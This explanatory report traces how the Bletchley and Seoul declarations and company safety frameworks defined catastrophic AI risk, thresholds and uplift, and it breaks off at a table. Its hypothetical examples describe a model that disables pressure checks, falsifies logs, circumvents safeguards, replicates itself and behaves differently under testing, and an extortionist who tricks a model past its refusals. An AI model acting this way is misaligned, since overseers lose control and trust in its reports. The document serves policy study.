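# Catastrophic Harm from Frontier AI in International Declarations, 2023 to 2026

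## What officials mean by frontier AI, catastrophe and thresholds

The first joint government declaration on the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems came out of a summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, does not define "catastrophic". Later declarations introduced other terms, including "severe risks" and "loss of control". Lawmakers and AI companies have since tried to attach numbers or tests to terms the declarations left undefined.

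### What a declaration commits a state to

A declaration here is a text that governments endorse politically but that, unlike a treaty, does not bind them under international law. Canada's justice department describes a declaration as a generally non-binding instrument that may have political or moral force, and that states do not sign and ratify.

A text called a declaration may or may not be legally binding. The United Nations' *Definition of key terms used in the UN Treaty Collection* lists declarations alongside conventions and charters among the names that states have given to binding instruments. Under the Vienna Conventions on the law of treaties, as the Samoa Ombudsman's *Definition of key terms* (2022) summarises them, a text is a treaty only if the parties intended to create legal rights and duties. The Bletchley governments gave no sign of intending this. They "affirm", "welcome",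 "resolve" and "encourage", but they set no duty with a deadline and appointed nobody to judge compliance.

So a government that endorsed the declaration and then did nothing about frontier AI would break no law. It would go back on its word, which does political damage, though sometimes only a little. *Declarations*, an entry in the United Nations' thesaurus, states that such acts "materialize a commitment of will" without the force of a legal norm. These commitments can still produce results. The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI risk, and this became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

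Why leave the central word undefined? Part of the answer is visible in the wording around it. Twice the Bletchley governments added the rider "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", once about how a country might classify risks and once about its policies. Three times they wrote "as appropriate", including in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The countries at the table included the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia. Had they fixed a death toll, each would have had to accept the figure at home and to explain what it would do about a model that could cause that many deaths. An undefined word spares them both arguments. (This is an inference from the text, not testimony from the negotiators.)

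The governments probably also chose a vague word partly because they knew too little to be precise. They conceded that the capabilities in question "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. A vague word lets governments agree that a danger exists before anyone can measure it, but it also lets them endorse the same sentence while planning for events of very different size.

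### Why the frontier moves

Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry, while a narrow system does one job, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The UK government's own definition, quoted by the legal news service Out-Law News in its report on the summit, covered only general-purpose models. The governments at Bletchley widened it to include narrow AI with capabilities that could cause harm, which might include a model that only designs proteins. Bengio and colleagues returned to the simpler usage, defining frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI.

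The Bletchley Declaration measures frontier AI against "today's most advanced models", and "today" can be read in two ways. If it means November 2023, the standard is fixed and more models meet it every year. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the standard rises with the technology. In practice, people have adopted the second reading. Bengio and colleagues were still writing "today's most advanced AI" in February 2026, when the phrase referred to different models.

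The level of capability that counts as frontier can rise quickly, and a model that leads the field at the start of a year may be unremarkable by the end of it. According to the same edition, AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

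"Frontier" ranks a model against other models, which is a poor measure of danger. A model that falls behind newer ones keeps all its abilities, and anyone with a copy can still misuse it. The newest model counts as frontier AI even if testers find nothing alarming in it. The term is convenient for a declaration because it never needs revising, but a regulator needs a more definite test to tell a company whether a rule applies to its model.

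### From an ability to a disaster

A model's ability leads to harm only if either someone wants to misuse it or the model tends to misuse it unprompted, an opportunity arises, and the safeguards fail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks broad classes of AI catastrophe into causal pathways of this kind, so that assessors can design tests and safeguards for each stage. Risk planners outside AI reason similarly. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), officials estimate the likelihood of a malicious attack by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

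In an invented example, a model can find weak points in the software that opens valves and doses chlorine for a town's water supply. An extortionist gets access to the model. The opportunity arises because the water company has left its control system reachable from the internet. The model's developer trained it to refuse such requests, but the extortionist passes the job off as a security inspection and the model complies. The company's alarm sends an alert to an inbox that nobody reads at the weekend. The town loses its drinking water for three weeks and the hospital has to move its patients. The town might have avoided all of this if the model had refused, the company had kept its control system off the internet, or someone had read the alert.

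The town could also lose its water without an extortionist. Suppose the company puts a model in charge of the pumps and instructs it to cut the electricity bill. If the model tends to pursue a target by any method that works, it might switch off the pressure checks, even though nobody intended harm. The cause would then be the model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do as distinct from what it is able to do, rather than a human attacker. Bengio and colleagues use the word misalignment for an AI's tendency to act against what people intend or value, or against human norms.

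Ability and propensity require different tests. Testers can check for an ability by giving a model the dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in, and seeing whether it succeeds. Propensity is harder to measure because it concerns how the model behaves when nobody is examining it. Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence that a model will behave well in real use, such as in a pumping station.

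### How large a catastrophe is

Outside AI, officials and scholars have been putting figures on "catastrophic" for years, and the figures are nowhere near each other.

The British thresholds for catastrophe are low. The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the dangers facing the United Kingdom. Officials take a reasonable worst case for each risk, score it from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions (human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations), and combine the scores into one. The top level, 5, is labelled "catastrophic". The 2025 edition's example indicators for it are more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties, or costs in the tens of billions of pounds. The scale appears to be the same in the current edition, from July 2026, since the figures for a "moderate" risk in Infosecurity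 Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and hundreds of millions of pounds) match level 3 of the 2025 table.

These are indicators, and a risk can reach level 5 in other ways. In the 2025 register, officials rated a failure of the water supply "minor", the lowest level. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) records that they raised it to "catastrophic" a year later, because further analysis pointed to much greater effects on essential services than they had expected. Ratings for AI deserve some caution if the rating for such a familiar risk can change that much in a year.

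AI has no rating of its own. British officials class it as a "chronic" risk, a slow pressure like climate change, and assess chronic risks by a separate method. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), part of the register it published three months before hosting the Bletchley summit, gives increased misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness as its examples of what AI might cause. The 2026 guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, although officials now also consider how it aggravates sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks.

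The United States Congress set a much higher threshold and gave no figures. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions are now in the U.S. Code, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would end in human extinction. Congress gave examples, from nuclear war and supervolcanoes to accidental or intentional threats from emerging technologies. The same section of the Code also defines a "catastrophic incident" as a national disaster that may, for instance, rapidly exceed the resources of state and local government, so "catastrophic" can describe a flood that overwhelms a state's emergency services as well as a setback to civilisation. When RAND (2024), a research institute, published the assessment that the Act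 called for, it kept the wording about civilisation and gave no death toll in its statement of the two risks.

The usual source for a numerical threshold for global catastrophe is an academic one, the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic. Bostrom and Cirkovic count a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars as a global catastrophe, even if some region escapes unharmed, but exclude one that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars. They deliberately left the range in between vague, writing that a precise cut-off did not seem "needful at this stage". Their list of past cases includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

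The British threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower than Bostrom and Cirkovic's. Level 5 in the British table starts at 1,000 deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic rule out an event that kills 10,000 people as too small, and the toll that clearly qualifies for them is 10 million, or 10,000 times the British minimum. An attack that killed 5,000 people in Britain would therefore be catastrophic by the official indicator but not by theirs.

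They also define "existential risk" more broadly than Congress did, including any permanent and drastic loss in the quality of life open to intelligent beings, with or without extinction. A future in which people survived but lived permanently in misery under machines they could not overrule would meet their definition but not the American one.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, complained that people who discuss AI use "catastrophic" and "existential" inconsistently and at times interchangeably. It proposed ranking crises by how well a state can respond rather than by the number of deaths, so that a catastrophic event is one that demands the highest levels of state response. This is awkward for international texts, because the same outbreak could be a catastrophe in a small country and a manageable emergency in a large one. The proposal came out in June 2024, after the Bletchley Declaration.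 The British impact scale, the American Act and the two academics' markers all existed by the time of the Declaration in November 2023, but the Bletchley Declaration uses none of them. Since 2024 some lawmakers have written figures into AI statutes.

### Three kinds of threshold, and two terms for testers

If a model crosses a threshold, someone must act. Bengio and colleagues call such arrangements "if-then commitments". Thresholds became more common in official texts and company policies from 2024 onwards, but they measure different things.

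A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. It is useful because a regulator can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do, but for the same reason it does not directly measure the model's capabilities.

A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers safeguards or a halt once a model has it. In the water company example, the threshold might be the ability to break into an industrial control system without an expert's help.

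A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of harm of a given size. An illustrative limit would be a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. This kind of threshold comes closest to what the public cares about, but it is the hardest to apply because someone has to estimate every step between an AI system's ability and the damage. Bengio and colleagues use the term more loosely and allow limits stated in words as well as numbers.

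Testers who apply a capability threshold need to know the model's uplift, which is how much it improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with other available tools. If the extortionist could have found the same instructions with a search engine, the uplift is small, however alarming the model's answer looks. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, marginal risk, for the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Both depend on the baseline, which moves as the frontier does. Once last year's model counts as one of the other available tools, a series of small improvements can add up to a large increase in the extortionist's ability to do harm without any single release showing much uplift.

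## 2023: the Bletchley Declaration names catastrophic harm

When governments first jointly addressed catastrophic risk from AI in 2023, hardly anyone had measured uplift. The case for concern rested instead on how companies build and release frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made that case at length. Anderljung, Barnhart and their 22 co-authors worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

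### The case for regulating frontier models

Many existing and proposed AI rules applied to particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules would miss some of the worst dangers of a general-purpose model, because nobody can list its abilities or its users beforehand. As a developer adds computing power and data, a model's overall error rate falls smoothly, but particular skills, from modular arithmetic to answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly, though other researchers dispute that the jumps are real. Users also keep finding new abilities after release, such as when they discovered that language models do better on some problems when asked to reason step by step. Anderljung and colleagues called this the unexpected capabilities problem.

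Even a known ability is hard to control once a model is in use, a difficulty called the deployment safety problem. A model skilled at copywriting can write a company newsletter or propaganda, and its developer cannot know in advance which users will ask for. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the training.

Once a model has been built, copies of it can spread, which is the proliferation problem. Creating one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less. Meta offered researchers access to its LLaMA model that February, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. In March a Stanford team spent under 600 dollars adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT.

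A company could release a model with a dangerous ability without knowing it, and by the time a user found it, criminals and hostile governments might already have copies. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments should step in before release, with safety standards, reporting duties and perhaps licences. They wrote that the models then in use did not appear to pose severe risks of this kind, but their argument holds even if no model is dangerous yet, because it rests on the possibility that release comes before discovery. This is a good reason to check models early, though the argument does not include an estimate of how probable a disaster is.

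"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its four examples are helping a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control by deception. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous". The Bletchley Declaration includes all four concerns in some form and also leaves that line undefined.

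### What British officials prepared

The British government adopted the word "frontier" but defined it by how models compared with one another instead of by how dangerous they were, applying it to models that "match or exceed" the best of the day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, four AI companies that launched an industry body in July 2023 had reserved the term for models that *exceed* existing ones, which would leave out every model already on sale. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, dismissed "frontier" as "an undefinable moving-target term" that spared current products from regulation. The British definition met part of his complaint because it included models that only matched the best, and so covered those behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

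In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, the UK government also set the summit's focus in advance on two kinds of risk: misuse, for example in biological attacks or cyberattacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's domestic policy.

In the last week of October, the UK government released a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, with a notice that it did not represent government policy. The paper is the best guide to what delegates could have known when they agreed to the word "catastrophic", and the evidence in it was limited. Models could already give users tailored instructions for laboratory work in biology, but studies had not yet compared this help with an ordinary web search. Models were also saving skilled cyberattackers time, but their output contained invented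 facts often enough to limit the benefit.

The officials described two ways people could lose control of AI. People might increasingly hand over decisions because AI is cheaper or better at making them, until taking those decisions back becomes too difficult. Or AI systems might try to gain influence and reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. No system at the time could copy itself and survive on its own. Many experts thought loss of control was very unlikely, many others thought it was a real possibility, and the officials called it "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

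Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented these findings on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that hundreds of AI experts had ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He promised to "push hard" at Bletchley for the first international statement on the nature of the risks. He saw no reason to rush to regulate and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. Anderljung and colleagues had also started from this incomplete understanding, but concluded that governments should intervene. A declaration suited Sunak's position because it let governments name the danger without legislating.

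The United States and the G7, the group of large advanced economies, acted in the same week. President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. Its opening paragraph lists national security risks alongside fraud, bias, disinformation and lost jobs. The order required AI developers to submit safety test results to the federal government. The compute threshold for mandatory reporting was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, as Michael Frank noted in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* was milder, offering voluntary guidance to developers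 of the most advanced systems.

### How the wording changed

The British had been circulating a draft of the declaration since at least mid-October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on a version dated 16 October. Several phrases in that version differ from those that governments accepted two weeks later.

| Draft, 16 October 2023 | Declaration, 1 November 2023 |
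|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

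The final declaration kept the draft's word "catastrophic" but dropped "dangerous". The draft passages quoted by Milligan and Deutsch use "dangerous" four times to describe AI capabilities, and negotiators replaced it with milder wording each time. The UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still calls the capabilities "potentially dangerous".

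The key sentence in the final text, published by the UK government, begins with "There is potential for", which means that harm is possible but gives no likelihood. The word "even" before "catastrophic" makes catastrophe the extreme end of a range that starts at "serious", so a government could accept the sentence while expecting only the lower end.

The Declaration's next phrase is "either deliberate or unintentional." In the water company example, the extortionist causes harm deliberately, while the model that switches off the pressure checks causes harm that nobody intended. The distinction matters for policy because the two kinds of harm need different remedies. Keeping a model away from criminals does not fix a fault in the model, and a model that follows instructions perfectly will also follow a criminal's.

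The governments then traced the harm to "the most significant capabilities of these AI models". "Significant" covers any powerful ability, including useful ones, so it does not help testers decide what to look for. "Dangerous" would have raised the question of which capabilities are dangerous. There is still a respectable argument for the broader word. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records participants at one of the summit's roundtables observing that the same properties of AI that promise advances in health and science also create the risks.

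Three sentences earlier comes the distinction between "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The draft had described machines that seek influence, which is only one of the two routes in the discussion paper. The final phrase is vaguer but wider, because it can also take in a society that gradually hands its decisions to systems it no longer understands. It also let governments that thought power-seeking machines were science fiction agree to the same text as governments that did not. (That last point is an inference; the delegations have not published their reasons.)

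Finally, the governments were "especially concerned" about domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about cases where frontier AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation". Cybersecurity and biotechnology are whole fields of work, and the declaration does not mention weapons, although Sunak had spoken of chemical and biological weapons six days earlier. The words "such as" introduce both parts of the list, which leaves room for other examples. Unlike the other two, the declaration presents disinformation as an existing problem that AI may make worse.

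### What the governments left out

The declaration gives no scale, probability, scenario or threshold for catastrophic harm. Other sources provided some of these details that same week. On 1 November, Harris (2023) said in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that AI-designed biological weapons could endanger "the lives of millions", far above the British register's minimum of 1,000 deaths for a catastrophe.

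The Bletchley Declaration gives neither a probability of catastrophic harm nor a scenario for it. Governments would have struggled to agree on a probability because experts were so far apart, but a scenario would have been easier, since the discussion paper contained several rough ones. Even one scenario would have let readers ask which step each government meant to block. The declaration states no cause of catastrophic harm beyond a powerful model and either malice or accident.

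According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some delegates suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until proven safe, perhaps once it reaches certain capability thresholds. Others proposed limits on how often an AI system may fail or surprise its users. At the roundtable on loss of control, participants agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but said there was not enough evidence to rule one out for future models. They also raised a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development. The declaration included none of this, and the chair listed the suggestions about proof and failure rates as matters for later summits.

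### Who agreed, and to what

All 28 countries represented at Bletchley, and the European Union, endorsed the text, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The presence of both the United States and China was the diplomatic achievement. Some people had told the prime minister not to invite China, and others had told him that China would never agree. Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that "Both were wrong." CSIS counted nine participating countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, where governments had held much of their earlier discussion of AI.

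Frank observed that discussion of cyberattacks seemed limited to criminals and other non-state actors, while many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington worried mainly about China. Broad agreement depended on avoiding an argument between rivals, so the declaration refers to intentional misuse without saying who might commit it. Its wording covers a state that uses AI to attack another's power grid as well as a gang that does the same.

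The governments agreed to identify the AI safety risks they shared and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would develop policies based on risk, and together they would support an international research network. They said developers of the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring those systems were safe, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. They also agreed to meet again in 2024. These commitments were steps towards understanding the danger, and the governments did not promise to keep it below any particular level.

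On 2 November a smaller group of governments than had signed the declaration agreed with companies to work together on testing new models before release. Sunak called these governments "like-minded". Their agreement was the first practical step towards looking for the catastrophic harm that the signatories had agreed was possible. The companies said they would allow independent evaluation of the next version of their models, and Britain and the United States were each setting up an AI safety institute to do such work.

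### The objection about present harms

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023) published the letter's main passages in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group organised the letter with the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

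In their letter, they objected to a closed event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers were now trying to shape the rules. Meanwhile, they wrote, algorithms were getting people fired and profiling them unfairly for loans, and police forces were using discredited software to predict crime. They argued that dealing with current harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group added that public bodies in Britain were already exposing citizens to error and bias on a massive scale.

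Part of this complaint came from inside the summit. Harris, who attended as US vice president, accepted that cyberattacks and biological weapons might threaten humanity's existence. But when an old man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She argued that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk. Participants at the roundtable on AI in society went further and described the societal risks of known frontier AI as an existential threat to democracy and human rights.

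Britain replied that other bodies already dealt with these harms and that the summit should not duplicate their work. In the UK government's closing summary, participants noted that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing ones, and called for equal urgency on both. Anderljung and colleagues had likewise presented frontier regulation as one part of a wider policy. The declaration partly reflects this position. Its early paragraphs mention housing, employment and justice, and the governments called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important".

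The critics objected to who attended the summit and what the attendees spent their time on. Few had claimed that governments could not address both present and catastrophic harms. Their objections were reasonable. About 150 representatives attended, most of the civil society groups in town met at a separate venue, and both items on the declaration's agenda for future work concern frontier risk. The evidence in late 2023 also favoured the critics, because people had already lost jobs and benefits to faulty algorithms, while the catastrophes in the discussion paper were projections.

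Their argument is weaker where it treats the remoteness of the harm as a reason to wait. If dangerous abilities can appear without warning and copies of a model cannot be recalled, preparation should start before anyone is harmed. Whether frontier models would develop that way was a factual question that neither side could settle in 2023.

### What became of disinformation

Disinformation was hard to assign to either camp because it was a present harm that might also grow into a very large one. Anderljung and colleagues had listed it alongside biological weapons. British officials left misinformation off the summit's main agenda, then split the topic in the discussion paper, putting accidental falsehoods under societal harms and deliberate campaigns under misuse. In a short news story, Milligan and Deutsch named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the draft declaration's particular concerns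 but did not mention disinformation. Negotiators may have added it late, or the story may simply have omitted it.

The Bletchley Declaration described disinformation as a risk that AI may amplify. Delegates at the summit discussed it mostly as a threat to elections and pointed to the G7's Hiroshima process, which included work specifically on disinformation. President Biden's executive order on AI grouped disinformation with fraud and bias, and listed national security risks separately.

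Disinformation was probably set aside in part because of uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do. Human propagandists were already cheap, as the UK government noted in its discussion paper, so a model that writes lies adds less than one that supplies scarce expertise in virology. The harm from disinformation also builds up over thousands of posts, so there is no single event to test for or set a limit on. Governments that disagree about free speech will also disagree about what counts as disinformation, but none of them defends homemade biological weapons. In Seoul in 2024, ministers wrote of "severe risks" and described capabilities related to weapons and the evasion of human oversight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI later included harmful manipulation, a narrower risk related to disinformation.

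## 2024: ministers in Seoul list the dangerous capabilities

At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not say which capabilities would allow a model to cause it. Six months later, some of them began to do so at a second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the second day, ministers agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4, they named two dangerous capabilities: helping people get chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

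A smaller group of leaders had met by video the day before and issued a statement less detailed than the ministers'. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed a "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue", and in an annex they agreed that coordinating the science of AI safety was important.

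The ministers wrote of "severe risks" and did not use the word "catastrophic". They gave no figure for "severe", but they counted a risk if it would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". Testers therefore have to judge the model as if its protections were off. In the water company example, they would first ask what the model could do for the extortionist if it never refused a request, and then how hard its refusals are to get around.

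### Help with chemical and biological weapons

Paragraph 1.3 concerns a model's potential to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. The ministers said such an ability "could" pose severe risks, but did not claim that any existing model had it.

"Meaningfully" excludes a model that only repeats what a textbook or a search engine would supply. It is a test of uplift, but the ministers did not say how much uplift counts or what baseline to measure it against. OpenAI later set its own baseline in its 2025 safety framework, which compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year stops the baseline from rising with every release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities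 in AI models, quotes the framework at length.

The four activities in the clause cover every stage from design to attack. A model that only helped someone buy restricted ingredients would count, and so would one that only helped with dispersal, since the ministers added "their means of delivery". The model does not have to help anyone finish a weapon, because "advancing" the work is enough.

"Non-state actors" means terrorists, cults, criminal gangs and people acting alone. The phrase leaves out governments' own weapons programmes, probably in part because treaties already bind states. In the same paragraph the ministers cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors. Governments also employ specialists, who would usually gain less from a model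 than an amateur would. A clause about states would also have raised the question of which ones it meant.

Paragraph 1.3 still leaves a gap, because it does not apply to a poor country with a few good chemists, which might gain a great deal from a model. The 2025 policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included a capability threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons.

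The clause also omits nuclear and radiological weapons, although many companies track all four CBRN types together. The most likely explanation is that a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which instructions can't provide. The clause doesn't cover accidents either. If a researcher followed a model's bad advice and let a virus escape, the clause wouldn't apply because nobody was trying to make a weapon. The evidence that models give real help with biological and chemical weapons came in 2025 and 2026.

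### Evading human oversight

Paragraph 1.4 covers a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The weapons clause omits propensity, which hardly matters there because the person who wants the weapon supplies the intention. A model may evade oversight without anyone intending it to, so its propensity matters as much as its capability.

The "or" makes this clause very broad. Read literally, it covers both a model that could fool its developers but has never tried to and one that repeatedly tries but gets caught.

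One of the ministers' examples of evasion is "safeguard circumvention", which would describe the model in charge of the town's pumps if it found a way round a lock that the engineers had put on the pressure checks. If it instead wrote false readings into the log, that would be deception, which the ministers paired with manipulation. The clause lists both only as ways of evading oversight, so it would cover a model that misled an engineer but not one that misled a million voters on a campaign's instructions.

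The last example is "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that a model copies itself to other computers and adjusts to keep running there. The ministers limited this example to replication without "explicit human approval or permission". This sensibly excludes backup copies that a company has its model make. But the ministers did not say whose permission counts, so the limit may also exclude a model that spreads as widely as it can because a criminal told it to.

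The clause is sharper than the Bletchley wording but narrower in one respect. It covers the evasion of human oversight, which leaves out a society that gradually hands its decisions to machines, because there people give up the oversight themselves. However, the ministers came close to an idea that negotiators had cut from the draft of the Bletchley Declaration, that AI systems might seek influence of their own. One possible reason is that China was not a party to the Seoul text.

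The ministers were more tentative about models that act with a high degree of independence than about weapons. They said it was important to gather "further empirical data" on such models, and in the same sentence acknowledged that misuse and misalignment had to be prevented. The most serious evidence of models evading oversight dates from the summer of 2026.

### Why cyberattacks are not on the list

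Cybersecurity was one of the two domains that "especially concerned" the governments at Bletchley. The ministers in Seoul mentioned it in neither clause. They did mention "malicious adversarial attacks" in paragraph 1.2, but they meant attacks on AI models, not attacks using them.

The ministers gave no reason for leaving out cyberattacks, but several are plausible. Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so a clause against that ability would also have affected people who defend networks. No treaty bans cyber weapons the way treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. Many of the governments present run their own cyber operations. The evidence that AI models made attackers more capable was also modest, since British officials had found six months earlier that the models mostly saved time for attackers who were already skilled.

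The ministers' list was open-ended, and companies added other dangers in their own safety frameworks. According to METR, the three most common dangers in those frameworks by December 2025 were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of further models. Of these, only biological weapons had been on the ministers' list. Of the 12 companies with frameworks, all but Naver, a South Korean internet company, named either cyberattacks or malicious software.

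### A promise of shared thresholds

The ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to "identify thresholds" at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without mitigation, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They set themselves only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France in February 2025, so rough drafts would have met the commitment.

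The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) described the outcome in stronger terms, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that companies would establish the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

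This went further than the Bletchley commitment, in which governments promised to understand the danger. At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers accepted that beyond some point the danger would be too great without safeguards, and that finding this point was partly their job. They also listed factors an assessment could consider, including a model's propensities, how well its safeguards resist attack, and the larger system it is built into. Those are the right factors to consider, but they make it harder to set a single threshold for all countries, because the same model can be more dangerous in one setting than in another.

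The 27 countries included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Ukraine. China attended in person and joined the safety discussion, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that it "is not part of the agreements". China had joined the United States in endorsing Bletchley's general warning, the broadest achievement of that summit, but it did not endorse the list made in Seoul.

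### What the companies promised

On 21 May, the day before the ministers finished, the Chinese company Zhipu signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and seven others. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the French summit. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the commitments in full.

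The framework had to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". "Intolerable" goes further than the ministers' word, "severe", because a company may still accept a severe risk after adding safeguards, whereas an intolerable risk is supposed to stop the work. The companies agreed to explain how they had chosen their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. They also accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which rules out thresholds too vague to check.

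If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue developing and deploying it only if it judged that safeguards would hold the remaining risk below that threshold. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk that low. No government made as strong a promise about AI at Bletchley or in Seoul.

The weak point is that each company chose its own thresholds, tested its own models and judged its own safeguards. It was to take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but two companies could set different limits and both comply. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes a reaction from the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng, who asked for thresholds that were "interoperable" between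 companies and countries. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, as saying that other regulation would obviously have to accompany a voluntary promise.

The companies also wrote that their approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future", as long as they explained the changes publicly. This was reasonable in 2024, since nobody yet knew how to measure most of the risks, but it has also made broken commitments very hard to identify.

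### Who has published a framework

Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20. METR counted 12 of the 20 as having published a safety framework as of December 2025. The other eight appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what each company has published.

| What the company has published | Signatories |
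|---|---|
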